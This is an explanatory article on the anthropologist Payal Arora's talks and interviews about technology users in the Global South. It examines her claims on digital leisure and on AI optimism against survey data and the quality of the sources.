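# Payal Arora's Talks and Interviews on Technology Users in the Global South

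## Who Payal Arora is and where she speaks

Payal Arora is a digital anthropologist from Bengaluru, India, and Professor of Inclusive AI Cultures at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She studies how people in the Global South use phones, social media and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In frequent talks and interviews, she tells mostly Western audiences that they misunderstand how the rest of the world uses technology.

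The Global South means the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Arora also uses the term "majority world", which in the show notes for the podcast *Digital Optimism with Payal Arora* means the 85 to 90 percent of people who live outside the West. In a 2025 interview with the Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester, her examples included the Chinese app WeChat, sari sellers in Bangladesh and women under the Taliban in Afghanistan. A claim about "the Global South" in one of her talks may therefore be based on any of several very different places.

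Digital anthropology uses long observation and interviews to study what digital tools mean to the people who use them. Utrecht University's *When it comes to digital culture*, the announcement of her appointment, describes Arora as looking at media cultures from the bottom up. In the Manchester interview, she said that large datasets show what people do on a platform, while fieldwork explains why. She holds that understanding why takes relatively little data, because the wish for intimacy, play or a better life for one's children is much the same everywhere. She added that any method reveals only part of the whole.

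Arora earned a first degree in English literature in Bangalore, a master's in international policy at Harvard and, in 2009, a doctorate at Columbia in a program on language, literacy and technology. Before graduate school, she sold art in San Francisco during the dot-com boom. In *Optimism and Opportunity in the Global South*, a 2024 podcast from the software-testing company Applause, she describes that job as training in how to read buyers and tailor a message to them, and says academics sell ideas in much the same way. She joined Erasmus University Rotterdam as an assistant professor in September 2009 and became a full professor there ten years later. In her curriculum vitae, Arora (2023) dates her move to Utrecht to January 2024.

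She has also co-founded two research groups. FemLab, started in 2020, studies how marginalized workers in the Global South fare on digital platforms and turns their experiences into recommendations for companies and governments. The Inclusive AI Lab followed at Utrecht in 2024. According to Utrecht University's *Inclusive AI*, Arora and Adobe's head of AI research co-lead a related consortium.

### The two books

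"Next billion users" is an industry phrase for people newly coming online, mostly by phone and mostly outside the West. Google had a team of that name that designed products for them. Arora took the phrase as the title of the book that made her widely known, *The Next Billion Users* (Harvard University Press, 2019). It draws on fieldwork in factory towns, slums, townships and favelas in India, China, South Africa, Brazil and the Middle East. She disputes the belief, common among aid agencies, that poor people go online chiefly to study, find work or look up health information. She describes Himalayan teenagers who share one computer along with its passwords and profiles, young women in Riyadh who stage a fashion show on YouTube, and young Indians who send Facebook friend requests to foreigners they have never met. Much of this is digital leisure, meaning use of the internet for play, romance,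 entertainment and company. She also asks why people in states with heavy surveillance appear to worry so little about privacy. Hans Dembowski of the development magazine *D+C*, in a review that Arora includes on her website, took her core message to be that young people in developing countries want what their peers everywhere want, but that the limits of their daily lives also apply online.

*From Pessimism to Promise* (MIT Press, 2024) moves from what people do online to how they feel about it. Arora argues that young people outside the West, especially marginalized ones, are hopeful about new technology, while Western academics, journalists and policymakers have sunk into "pessimism paralysis", her name for a despair that leaves them feeling unable to act. She does not dismiss their fears, but she thinks they overlook how the internet gives people with few other freedoms a space in which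 to become someone. She draws lessons for designers from fieldwork in places such as Brazil, India and Bangladesh. They cover online spaces for sex, pleasure and care, the ways women's collectives share digital ownership, and indigenous approaches to sustainability, which she contrasts with Western ideas such as degrowth. The book's emphasis seems to have shifted while she was writing. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Payal Arora*, she came to its Bellagio residency in April 2023 to work on a book about how AI-driven decisions on social media affect the next billion users, and about the need to reduce algorithmic harm. By that November, her CV listed the book under its present, more hopeful title.

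Several other terms recur in her talks. "Rational optimism" is her name for being hopeful about technology while fully aware of its risks. "Surveillance of care" is tracking that people welcome because it protects them, as when a family follows a woman's taxi ride on a phone. Two more terms come from other people, and Arora uses them mostly to disagree. "Data colonialism" is the theory that technology companies extract data from people much as colonial powers extracted land and labor; "algorithmic colonialism" is a close variant. "AI for Good" refers to charitable or development projects that apply AI to social problems.

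### Stages, studios and newspapers

Arora has given two TEDx talks. The first, at Erasmus University, was about who controls the future of the internet and went online in January 2017. The second, in Bengaluru in March 2022, was about whether the world needs more innovation. She has spoken more regularly at technology festivals. In September 2019 she spoke at Techfestival in Copenhagen, on a program with the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, and at NEXT in Hamburg, a conference for marketing and digital professionals. She spoke at NEXT again in 2020 and 2024. In May 2024 she gave a keynote at re:publica, the Berlin festival on digital society.

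Arora also spoke to companies, particularly in the year after the first book. She spoke at a KPMG launch in Mumbai in August 2019, to the telecom operator Liberty Latin America in Panama that September, and to Spotify in Stockholm in November, about the effect of new users on the stripped-down version of its app. In February 2020 she addressed a Hamburg summit of more than 500 IT decision-makers. Her talks for development organizations included a media-development symposium in Bonn sponsored by Deutsche Welle in November 2019, a United Nations Development Programme event in March 2021, and one for the Danish Refugee Council that September. At academic conferences, including CHI on human-computer interaction in May 2022 and FAccT on fairness and accountability in June 2023, she has spoken to designers and computer scientists who build or audit digital systems.

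Arora's first book led to interviews in 2019 with *The Boston Globe* (January), the Belgian daily *De Standaard* and the Canadian public broadcaster CBC (March), the Dutch *NRC Handelsblad* (April), and the Spanish *El Confidencial* and the Indian television channel NDTV (July). She has also written opinion pieces, including one for Quartz in November 2019 on myths about new internet users and one for the technology site Rest of World in March 2021 on the limits of AI. Her podcast appearances include a Google-funded episode of the design show *99% Invisible* in October 2020 and Bridging the Gaps' *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), an interview about her second book.

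### How the hosts changed

Arora's website has a list of talks for each book, and the two lists differ considerably. The first has 49 entries, from May 2019 to October 2022, and many are talks to chief information officers, product managers and aid agencies. In the Manchester interview, she said that almost every major technology company contacted her after *The Next Billion Users*, because their own data showed people using the internet for leisure and few researchers were writing about it. A testimonial in her curriculum vitae is consistent with her account. Michael Coakley, head of communications at Liberty Latin America, thanked her for a talk that suited a company trying to "reach the next billion users".

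The second list, from Arora's page for *From Pessimism to Promise*, has 45 entries from April 2024 to November 2026. None of the hosts is a telecom operator, consultancy or streaming service. Universities account for about a third of the entries, up from roughly one in six in the first list. Theaters and arts venues are also more common, including Schauspiel Köln and the Rotterdam art lab V2 in January 2025 and the Dutch theater festival that September. Public bodies, such as Germany's federal agency for civic education in November 2024, are more common too. Aid agencies have almost disappeared. The book's argument may partly explain the change, since Arora says she wrote it against a pessimism that academics lead. But she titled the list "Select Talks", so it may also partly reflect what she now chooses to display. She did continue to work with companies, and in 2025 she was advising Google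 on the safety of women and girls online.

The talks also moved away from the people they are about. About ten of the earlier events had hosts in the Global South, in cities such as Mumbai, Bangalore, Lahore and Panama City. Only three of the later 45 did, in Pune, Istanbul and South Africa.

For 2026 she lists eleven engagements, nine of them in Europe:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Critical AI, University of Applied Sciences, Vienna; Responsible AI hub, Ottawa; TU Delft festival; Undone Computer Science conference, Luxembourg |
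| May | HAU theater, Berlin; Katapult Festival, Netherlands |
| September | Paradiso debate, Netherlands; 25th anniversary of ICTU, the Dutch government's IT body |
| October | Mozilla Festival, Barcelona |
| November | Hans Franken Lecture, Leiden University; Groningen Declaration Network, South Africa |

The entries from May onward give only a month, so they seem more like an advance program than a record of talks she had already given. She has also begun to present a newer book, *The Library of the Incalculable*. Internet Archive Europe's listing, *The Library of the Incalculable by Dr Payal Arora*, is for an Amsterdam event on the book, with V2 as partner.

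Arora is a very busy speaker, but the total number of her talks is hard to establish, and the published figures are best read as round numbers. Quartz's *Payal Arora*, a biography from about 2019, gives 160 talks in 40 countries. *Payal Arora*, from her speakers' agency, VBQ Speakers, gives about 200 in 54. The figure then rises to "350+" in 67 countries in Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. Payal Arora*. A later Utrecht University biography and *Bio*, on Arora's own website, both give 350+ in 85 countries. These are all her own figures or her hosts' versions of them, and the number of talks does not rise consistently with the number of countries. Her curriculum vitae already gave 350+ in late 2023, before any of the 45 talks on the second list. Those 45 talks took place in only 14 countries, too few to explain the rise of 18.

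### What survives of the talks

Only a title and a date survive for most of these events. The fuller records vary in quality, which matters for anyone who wants to quote her.

Several of the best-known talks exist only as video. Arora supplied an abstract for her re:publica keynote, *From Pessimism to Promise*, which appears beside the recording. *Why are Western people wrong*, from the Dutch lecture series Universiteit van Nederland, has a three-sentence description. Abstracts are weak evidence of what a speaker said on the day. The abstract for *Pessimism to Promise*, her November 2025 talk in Istanbul (Arora, 2025), repeats the book's publicity almost word for word, and its date is a day later than the one on her own list.

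Arora's September 2024 NEXT talk is available as a video, presented in NEXT Conference's *Reflections on Inclusive AI* (2024), and as a live blog, NEXT Conference's *Payal Arora* (2024). The blogger typed a summary in the room as she spoke and warned that such notes are "prone to error". The blog is a fair guide to her examples and the order of her points, but the phrasing may be the blogger's.

Interviews are closer to her own words, though they have usually been edited. Applause cut its transcript for brevity. Newspaper interviews are shorter still, and many appeared in Dutch, German or Spanish, so any English quotation from those is a translation. The *99% Invisible* episode *The Next Billion Users* has a clean transcript with named speakers. In it, the host, Mars, discloses Google's payment and says he still chose whom to talk to. Even so, he picked short clips of Arora to fit his story.

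The Manchester transcript, by contrast, runs to nearly an hour with little sign of cutting, but it appears to have been made by speech-recognition software and identifies speakers by number instead of name. It gives the title of her first book as "Next Villain Users" and turns the "tech bros" from whom she wants to reclaim optimism into "tech pros". Another error affects her central claim. When she explains that companies should not think of new users as driven by utility, the transcript has "leader driven" where she evidently said "leisure driven".

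Even an accurate transcript of Arora's talks and interviews can contain an imprecise claim. She told Applause that a majority of the world's countries criminalize homosexuality, but in Manchester she put the number at about 67, which is roughly a third. She was speaking without notes both times, and statistics from her interviews need an outside check before anyone relies on them.

The most useful records of Arora's argument are the Applause and Manchester interviews and her own articles. In the interviews she has room to give reasons and answer questions, unlike in a keynote abstract or a newspaper quotation. The two interviews also cover much of the same ground within about a year of each other, so a reader can often use one to work out a garbled sentence in the other.

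## People go online for pleasure first

In interviews about *The Next Billion Users*, Arora extended her argument about digital leisure, saying that if poor people go online mainly to flirt, play games and watch films, then projects that expect them to look for jobs and check crop prices will fail. In *The Next Billion Tech Users Are Just Like the Rest of Us* (2019), an interview in the blockchain magazine BREAKER, she said that even people in low-income communities are not "utility-driven subjects".

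Arora makes one claim about what most people do online and another about why projects fail, and the two need different evidence. Someone who spends most evenings watching films may still value ten minutes of job hunting. A project can also fail because people have no way to act on what it offers, even if they would like it. Arora's best-known story is mainly evidence about why projects fail.

### The kiosks and the movie vans

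The story comes from her first development project, in southern India in the early 2000s. Mars places it in Bangalore. In *A new view of the fortune at the bottom of the digital pyramid*, a strategy+business review of her 2019 book, Theodore Kinni places it in a rural region, which better fits the story's farmers and remote villages.

The project team set up kiosks that looked like cash machines but gave out information. The team expected women to look up health advice, farmers to check crop prices and children to practice their English. A screen in what was more or less the only restaurant ran a nonstop ticker of regional weather and other useful facts. The project also funded cybercafes and sent vans with computers to outlying villages to tell people about the internet. Villagers had never heard of it, so the team also promised to show a film to draw a crowd.

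Within six months people knew the vans as "movie vans". Villagers dressed up for the evening show and treated the internet demonstration as an intermission, when they could go to the toilet. Children played games such as Pac-Man on the kiosks, and the community information centers turned into places to meet friends. Arora told Mars that a love of entertainment was the one thing people of every caste and background shared, partly because they had long stretches with nothing to do when they weren't farming.

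The farmers had a different reason for ignoring the kiosks. They already knew they were selling far below the city price, but once they had brought their crop to market they could not afford to take it home. The buyers knew this, and there was more produce than anyone needed. The women also knew about contraception already, but much depended on whether a husband would use it and whether the couple had a son yet. Arora concluded that the team had based the whole program on the condescending assumption that poor people were poor because they lacked information.

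Her account of the farmers is persuasive, but it has little to do with pleasure. The designers mistook a lack of bargaining power for a lack of information, and their price service would have failed even in a village with no interest in films. Her account also leaves open whether prices would help a farmer who can store a crop or choose between markets. The gaming kiosks are weaker evidence about what adults want. A public machine attracts whoever has time to spare, often children, and we can learn little from their games about what a farmer would do with his own phone.

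Mars disclosed that Google had paid for the episode and pointed out that Arora did not work for the company. The story was already in Arora's book, but the sponsorship affected how Mars used it. He presented failures like the kiosks as the reason Google set up its Next Billion Users team, whose researchers spend time in users' homes, and so turned a story about other people's mistakes into an advertisement for Google's method.

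His other guest, the Google design director Asif Baki, told a similar story about shopkeepers in Bangalore. A colleague wanted to digitize their ledgers, but the shopkeepers said the sums took five minutes at the end of the day and were no trouble. Baki added that several other ledger apps had succeeded in India. So small traders there do adopt practical tools when the tools solve a problem they have.

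### The leisure divide

Researchers usually describe two digital divides, one in access to technology and one in the skills needed to use it, such as literacy. Arora adds a third, the "leisure divide", which concerns motivation. In a passage Kinni quotes from the book, Arora writes that the term is about understanding what the global poor want from their digital lives and why it matters to them.

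In her interview with BREAKER, she described it more as a gap in attention. Media companies see poor people as customers for entertainment, she said, while researchers, policymakers and charities idealize them and overlook what they do on their phones. She later traced the gap to the way scholars phrase their questions. She told the Global Development Institute that media scholars ask open questions about how American teenagers use an app, but development scholars ask how young people in the Global South use it to learn mathematics, or how women use it for health. Such questions steer researchers away from play. She admitted that she had once left play out of her own findings to suit a funder.

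Showing that experts overlooked something common is easier than proving a general rule about people's motives, and Arora's fieldwork offers many examples of such oversights. When she volunteered at a cybercafe in Almora, a town in the Himalayas, she expected to find teenagers exploring the web. Instead, boys and girls were chatting with each other online from computers in the same room and stealing glances, while their friends kept watch outside.

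Romance is still one of Arora's favorite examples. In *'Fear is a privilege'*, an interview for the Egyptian news site Ahram Online, she said that many young people in India, Nigeria and Brazil named it as their first reason for going online (Abdelsattar, 2025). She said some young people skip meals or work three shifts to pay for the data to chat with a girl. She takes this as evidence against the idea that people secure food and shelter before pursuing higher needs.

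At least part of the aid sector seems to have taken an interest in the idea, even though aid agencies had been the main target of Arora's 2019 book. In 2021 the innovation service of UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, commissioned her to carry out field research in Brazil for a report called *The Digital Leisure Divide and the Forcibly Displaced*.

Her more recent examples often involve earning money. She told Abdelsattar about Venezuelan refugees on the Brazilian border who build small online businesses and learn to game the platforms' algorithms. In Bangladesh during the pandemic, women sold saris from home over Facebook Live. They enjoyed the compliments and chatting with customers about jewelry, and Arora says the confidence they gained changed how their families treated them. The pleasure was part of these women's work, so their leisure and labor can't be strictly separated.

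### Piracy and "less innovation"

If entertainment matters this much to people, its price is a question of fairness. Kinni notes that in some places without movie theaters, a DVD can cost a week's wages. Arora told BREAKER that Western media companies had shut poor audiences out and then accused them of lacking morals. She said the companies spent millions on enforcement, with some messages likening piracy to terrorism, instead of working on an affordable version of Netflix. She added that the United States ignored British copyright for its first hundred years, until it had industries of its own.

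By 2025 she had added a commercial argument. She told Abdelsattar that people who download films illegally were never going to buy a ticket, and that a studio can learn from 42 million downloads of a show what audiences like before it invests in the next one. She also said that in many countries a movie ticket costs half a person's salary, which is hard to believe as a general figure. High prices are a good argument for the book's proposal that companies offer cheaper legal films, but a weaker one for copying, particularly where the film comes from an Indian or Nigerian producer whose whole audience has little money.

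Her other well-known conclusion is that the poor "need less innovation". She compares their treatment to that of dying patients in a clinical trial, with unproven technologies tried on them because they supposedly have nothing to lose. Pilot projects often fail, and poor people are the least able to cope when they do. She contrasts this with AltSchool, a Californian school venture with money from the Zuckerberg family, where children sat on beanbags and followed lessons arranged as playlists. It failed and the parents were angry. She said such experiments are rarely done on rich children but happen every day in poorer countries.

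One of her examples is One Laptop Per Child, a program to supply cheap computers to schoolchildren. She thinks governments could have spent its budget on reforming institutions. In the book she also attacks Hole-in-the-Wall, a project in which children taught themselves on public computers. She argues that its reported results, including rural children learning molecular biology on their own, were exaggerated, and Kinni found this convincing. Arora had seen a similar failure herself in the Himalayas, where an organization tried to replace doctors with diagnostic software. Patients did not describe their symptoms in terms the algorithm recognized, so much of what they said ended up in the category "other".

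The slogan, which also gave her 2022 TEDx talk its title, *Why the World Needs less Innovation?*, goes further than her own examples. She approves of cheap mobile data and China's technology industry, but opposes testing unproven products on people who cannot absorb the losses. Kinni complains that the book offers no alternatives to the approaches it criticizes. In an interview with BREAKER, Arora did suggest building tools that assist teachers, doctors and other intermediaries instead of replacing them. When she interviewed innovators outside the West for a UNESCO report, she had found them under pressure to design apps that ran without human help, because dramatic claims sell better. Her principle is sensible, though in the BREAKER interview she named no project that had followed it and succeeded.

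### Jio and the usage data

Arora often cites Jio, the mobile network that made data very cheap in India, to show that pleasure is the main reason people go online, not just a common one. She has told the story in two ways.

In 2019 Arora described how Jio marketed itself by making four kinds of content free under what it called the ABCD principle: astrology, Bollywood, cricket and devotion. She said that most users in such countries spend their time on sites like these rather than on job listings or crop prices, and that Jio understood this and used it to attract young people.

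In 2025 she told the Global Development Institute that Jio had analyzed its usage data, found that most usage fell into those four categories, and built its campaigns and designs around them. In this version, the company's figures confirmed what she had concluded from fieldwork about a decade earlier, before she had the data.

Both accounts could be true if Jio studied its customers first and made the offer afterward. But if the figures came from a period when the four categories were free, they would partly measure the effect of the price. Arora gave no percentage, date or published source in either interview, so her listeners could not tell whether the study came before the offer.

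Even if a reliable figure put entertainment at 80 percent of traffic, it could take up a much smaller share of people's time and make up a still smaller share of what they would miss most. Network operators measure traffic in bytes, and a film uses many thousands of times more data than a crop price or a message from an employer. Devotion and astrology are also awkward examples of leisure, because someone who consults an astrologer about a wedding date or follows a temple service online may regard it as a duty or as practical help.

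Long fieldwork in several countries is good evidence that people widely use the internet for leisure and that development organizations overlooked this. It cannot establish whether most use is for leisure. Measuring that share would require surveys or phone logs from a representative sample of users, with time and data traffic counted separately.

### Is leisure good for people?

Interviewers have asked Arora whether online entertainment is good for people. She told BREAKER that this was like asking whether binge-watching *Breaking Bad* was good or bad for her. She called it wasteful but human, and said that people who skip a meal for mobile data have decided what they value. In *Who are the next billion users and what do they want?*, she told the TechCrunch journalist Crichton (2019), "Let's drop the morality and let's start engaging with the reality."

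Arora sometimes brings morality in by defending leisure for its useful results, which is close to the standard she criticizes aid agencies for applying. Later in the BREAKER interview, she said that leisure lets people imagine a life outside their own world, which makes them dissatisfied and starts them toward demanding social change. She told Abdelsattar that young people who go online for romance learn to use translation tools and gain confidence.

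BREAKER also asked whether she was against development itself, and she did not answer yes or no. She described development as a project that followed colonial rule and set a single path for poor countries to reach where the West is. She said that countries which did catch up had often broken the rules now urged on others, as China did by protecting its own companies. She also traced the World Trade Organization, the World Bank and UNICEF to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Of the three, only the World Bank began there, but her point about protectionism does not depend on that mistake. She said that universal rights, such as gender equality and free expression, are worth fighting for, so she seems to object more to the prescribed route than to the idea of progress.

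Arora gave a less complete answer when asked whether entertainment distracts people from contesting their place in the world. She said that the poor are typical users, not exotic ones, and that a parent in a South African township worries about a child's hours of gaming just as a parent in Boston does. She may well be right, but distraction could still do more harm where people have more to contest. When the interviewer turned to activism, she said that activists organize on the same platforms people use to plan weddings. She warned that the results can be ugly, as when crowds in Pakistan mobilized online to demand the hanging of Asia Bibi, a woman accused of blasphemy. Neither answer establishes whether people become less political when they have more films to watch. A listener to the *99% Invisible* episode raised the same worry in a comment, calling the lesson of the movie vans "bread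 and circuses, Silicon Valley edition".

In November 2025 Arora joined a discussion in Qatar Foundation's Doha Debates series, *Social Media: Has technology transformed childhood or hijacked it?* Doha Debates' *Technology* page lists the 97-minute discussion without naming its speakers. She was not in the December episode on entertainment, for which Doha Debates (2025) announced the media adviser Marya Bangee, the writer Nicholas Carr and the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke.

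Lembke's argument there seriously challenges the 2019 claim, though she was not answering Arora. She said that modern entertainment hijacks the brain's reward pathway, so that people need more and more pleasure to feel any at all. If she is right, a teenager who gives up meals for mobile data may be acting compulsively, and his sacrifice is poor evidence of what the data is worth to him. Arora has moved some way toward this view. She told Abdelsattar that a person who is constantly online could be an addict, while someone who uses the internet less may be more fulfilled.

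Abdelsattar also asked whether leisure had become another form of extraction, with small in-app purchases and showy consumption deepening inequality. Arora conceded that companies now make money from every click and every moment of distraction. But she maintained that unstructured time still gives people room to play with the rules and sometimes reinvent them, and that much new digital art begins that way. Her answer explains why leisure is valuable to users, but the question was also about who profits from it, and Jio, her favorite evidence that the poor want entertainment, earns its money by selling them the data to watch it.

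## Why young people outside the West are hopeful about AI

Arora's early public work was mostly a warning against faith in technology. In 2019 she said that the poor needed less innovation. *AI isn't going to save us* (Arora, 2021) extended that warning to artificial intelligence. It opens with Intel's TrailGuard, a camera system that photographs suspected elephant poachers and alerts park rangers. Arora saw TrailGuard and similar projects supported by Microsoft, Google and Alibaba as signs of a renewed belief that AI will succeed where humans fail.

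Since 2024 Arora has mostly argued against despair. Both books criticize the main error of a profession she belonged to, and she explained the change of target to Anuradha Ganapathy, the doctoral researcher who interviewed her for the Global Development Institute. She wrote the first book from inside the development world, so she could criticize aid agencies from experience. By the second book she thought academics were doing more damage, because they supply the press with one gloomy book after another and add about five pages on hope at the end.

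The two positions are compatible up to a point. In an essay for the Manchester institute's blog, Ganapathy cites Arora for the view that the enemies are technological determinism, the belief that technology itself decides how a society turns out, and solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical fixes. People who expect AI to rescue or ruin Kenya leave out what Kenyans will do with it. Arora, in *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, an essay for a 2026 industry report, praises projects that treat AI as "a collaborator, not a savior". In Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, community health workers use AI on phones to help them read cheap diagnostic tests. This follows her 2019 advice to assist such workers instead of replacing them. She also praises monsoon forecasts that helped 38 million Indian farmers decide what and when to plant, unlike the on-screen prices in her kiosk story,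 which farmers could not act on.

In 2019, Arora objected to the idea that poor people make good subjects for unproven technology because they have nothing to lose. She has since come close to making that argument herself. In D+C's *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, she said that AI tools make things up but can still tutor children whose parents cannot help with homework, since this is "better than having no support at all". A family that uses a chatbot has at least chosen to do so, unlike a village that an agency picks for a pilot, but wrong answers still harm a child who has nobody to check them.

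### The gap as she describes it

Arora's two big keynotes of 2024 presented the contrast to European audiences. At NEXT in Hamburg, she began with BYD, the Chinese carmaker that Elon Musk mocked in 2011. She said it had since overtaken Tesla in electric cars. According to NEXT's live blog, *Positive provocations on designing inclusive AI* (2024), she recalled that her family in India had waited 11 years for a telephone line. India now has some of the cheapest mobile data in the world. She said countries in the Global South now want to be China, not the United States.

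Before the re:publica keynote in Berlin, Arora told the organizers that pessimism paralysis creates "an impotence in our thinking and doing" (*Why it is not naive to imagine a positive digital future*, 2024). She worried that Europeans, acting on their fears, would destroy the few online spaces that young people elsewhere value most.

Arora rejects two common explanations for the gap, late access and naivety. The first is that people in poorer countries will turn gloomy once they have lived with the technology as long as the West has. She told Ganapathy that many of them are already ahead. For a decade, WeChat has been the kind of all-purpose app that Musk wants X to become, and India built its public system for digital identity and payments for a fraction of what Europe spent on failed attempts at independence. In response to the charge of naivety, Arora said that people in the Global South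 already know the risks, because they are among the first to lose work to AI and suffer a disproportionate share of online abuse.

China's lead helps explain why young people there are hopeful about AI, but it does little to explain hope in Burundi. Arora's reply to the claim that these young people are naive works best for harms they can see. A woman who has received threats online knows about harassment, but she may not know what a company does with her messages.

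Arora gives three reasons. The Global South is young, and young people have most of their lives ahead of them. Many have also seen technology improve their lives, above all through cheap data. As she told Abdelsattar, "When your baseline is struggle, progress feels real". Her most original reason is freedom. Where law, family and custom restrict ordinary life, a small freedom online can feel very large, so people are hopeful because of their circumstances, not despite them. This includes economic freedom. In small towns that governments and companies ignore, parents expect their children to become farmers or cleaners like them, but some of the young people she studied were making a living by selling pickles to emigrants on TikTok.

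Arora suggests several causes of Western gloom, including age, nostalgia, lost influence and Brexit. But she also told Siebert, in *3 Questions on what a positive digital future could look like*, that Europeans "do indeed have reason for concern", because deepfakes could damage trust in institutions that have given them decades of peace and prosperity. So she treats some Western fear, like hope elsewhere, as a sensible response to circumstances.

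### Freedom online and restriction offline

Arora's most frequent example is Afghan women. The Taliban have shut them out of schools, most jobs and much of public life, and Arora told Applause that they cannot even sing in public. Online, they can give their opinions and hear from Afghans abroad who have not forgotten them. Arora finds it absurd to ask them whether they worry about giving a technology company their data.

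Her second case is gay people in countries that criminalize homosexuality. She told Siebert that gay Ugandans were secretly finding companionship online after parliament passed its anti-gay bill. The Bangladeshi women who sold saris over Facebook Live faced a milder restriction. Their in-laws expected them to earn money and do all the housework, and live video let them do both from home. Safety campaigns often advise women to lock their profiles against harassers, but a seller with a locked profile has no customers, a result Arora calls a gendered ceiling.

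These cases are a good reason to judge Facebook against what a user could do without it rather than against an ideal internet. They are weaker evidence of optimism about AI, because most of them involve social media and messaging, which people were using long before chatbots. People can also value a technology without expecting a good future. An Afghan woman may treasure her phone because she expects nothing from her country. And the Taliban's rule is so extreme that it can explain little about the mood of young people in Jakarta or São Paulo.

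### What the surveys found

Arora often says that survey after survey supports her, and she is right about the broad contrast between the West and elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. Overall, 59 percent said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent said they made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

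The same data barely support her claim that the West is becoming more pessimistic while everyone else becomes more hopeful. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. In India, one of her main examples of hope, nervousness rose by 14 points in the last year of that period, the largest increase of any country in the data, while excitement rose by only 2. One year is too short to establish a trend, but this change is what we would expect if the late-access explanation were right.

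The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80 percent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But the survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Most Nigerians work informally, so an employee with an internet connection is already unusual there. Stanford HAI notes the opposite pattern in data on whole populations, where AI use rises with national income. CSIS's *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?* describes emerging economies as more hopeful than rich ones but less ready to adopt the technology.

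Ipsos relies heavily on online panels, and South Africa was the only sub-Saharan country it polled. Its samples in many middle-income countries are more urban and educated than the general population. So the most quoted evidence of hope in the Global South comes largely from people with better prospects than the refugees and villagers in Arora's fieldwork.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries is a better test because Pew interviewed people face to face in places such as India, Brazil and Kenya. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

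| Country | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 50 | about 11 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 |
| Mexico | 35 | 13 |
| Kenya | 31 | 17 |
| Sweden | 31 | 22 |
| South Africa | 30 | 18 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 |
| India | 19 | 16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 22 |

Brazilians were about as worried about AI as Americans, and Kenyans were no more positive about it than Germans, although Arora had told Siebert that anyone who went to Brazil or Kenya would feel young people's positive energy. Indians were much less worried than Americans but only slightly more excited. Excitement outweighed concern only in Israel and South Korea, neither of which is a poor country.

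Pew's results probably differ from Ipsos's partly because Ipsos let people say they were both excited and nervous. But Pew's figures make it hard to speak of a "contagion of optimism" across the whole Global South, because people in some large Asian countries are hopeful while those in much of Latin America are not.

Hope also varies within countries. Pew found that men, younger adults and people with more education were generally more excited about AI. Arora partly explained the gender gap when she told Abdelsattar that many women stay offline because of deepfake pornography and misogyny. She called this "a rational response to unsafe digital environments". Earlier in the same interview she had called fear a privilege, but that description doesn't fit these women.

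### Age and other explanations

Age seems an obvious explanation for the gap. SmartBrief's *I’m so excited — about AI — and I just can’t hide it* describes a chart of Ipsos and United Nations data in which countries with younger populations are more optimistic. Arora told Siebert that more than half of people in South Asian and sub-Saharan countries are under 25. That is right for most of Africa and for Pakistan, but India's median age is now about 28.

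The exceptions are too large for age to be the main cause. China and Thailand are among the most hopeful countries, yet their median age is slightly higher than that of the United States. Brazil is several years younger than the United States and just as worried. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This counts against the idea that youth explains the gap, and against the claim, which Arora rejects, that people are hopeful because they lack schooling.

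*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) considers other explanations for a similar gap in a 2023 survey of 31 countries. People whose officials are corrupt or inconsistent may prefer the precision of an algorithm, or people outside the West may see machines differently. The first explanation resembles Arora's argument about restriction, since in both cases technology looks good compared with a bad alternative.

If they were right, hope should be highest where people trust the state least, but in Ipsos's data it is closer to the reverse. In Singapore, 81 percent of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76 percent in Indonesia and 31 percent in the United States. These figures are not decisive, because some people may be wary of criticizing a government to a pollster. Still, visible progress fits the pattern better than restriction does. People in China, Indonesia and Singapore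 have seen living standards rise fast under governments that promote technology, and many probably expect the next technology to help as well.

### "Pessimism is a privilege"

Arora's best-known line is about the "privilege of pessimism". According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Flipping the Narrative*, the title of her second book at first referred to this phrase. She tried it on two Americans of opposite politics at the foundation's Bellagio residency, and it excited one and upset the other. She dropped the phrase from the cover but has used it in talks and interviews ever since.

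*The privilege of pessimism* (Arora, 2025) makes a factual claim, that pessimism is a privilege of people who can live with despair, and a moral claim, that hope is "our moral imperative".

The factual claim is roughly correct as a comparison between the United States and Indonesia, but it looks doubtful within countries. Arora told D+C that the most pessimistic people are often well-off, such as those who need a digital detox because they own five devices. But Pew found more excitement among the better educated. In a separate American survey cited by Stanford HAI, 73 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public, even though the experts have more security than most Americans. In her 2026 essay, Arora links American skepticism about AI to a loss of faith in social mobility, noting that only 38 percent of Democrats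 under 50 still believe in it. Their skepticism seems to reflect worsening prospects more than comfort.

Even if the factual claim is true, the moral claim does not follow, because a person's comfort or desperation does not determine whether their fear or hope is justified. David Carty, the host of the Applause podcast, came close to raising this problem when he asked why people in the Global South were hopeful although climate change, inequality, harassment and government reprisals threatened them more. Arora answered that people cannot do without hope because it makes them get up and look for new ideas. She added that teenagers are optimistic by nature and that AI can help control the harms it causes, for instance by detecting synthetic images.

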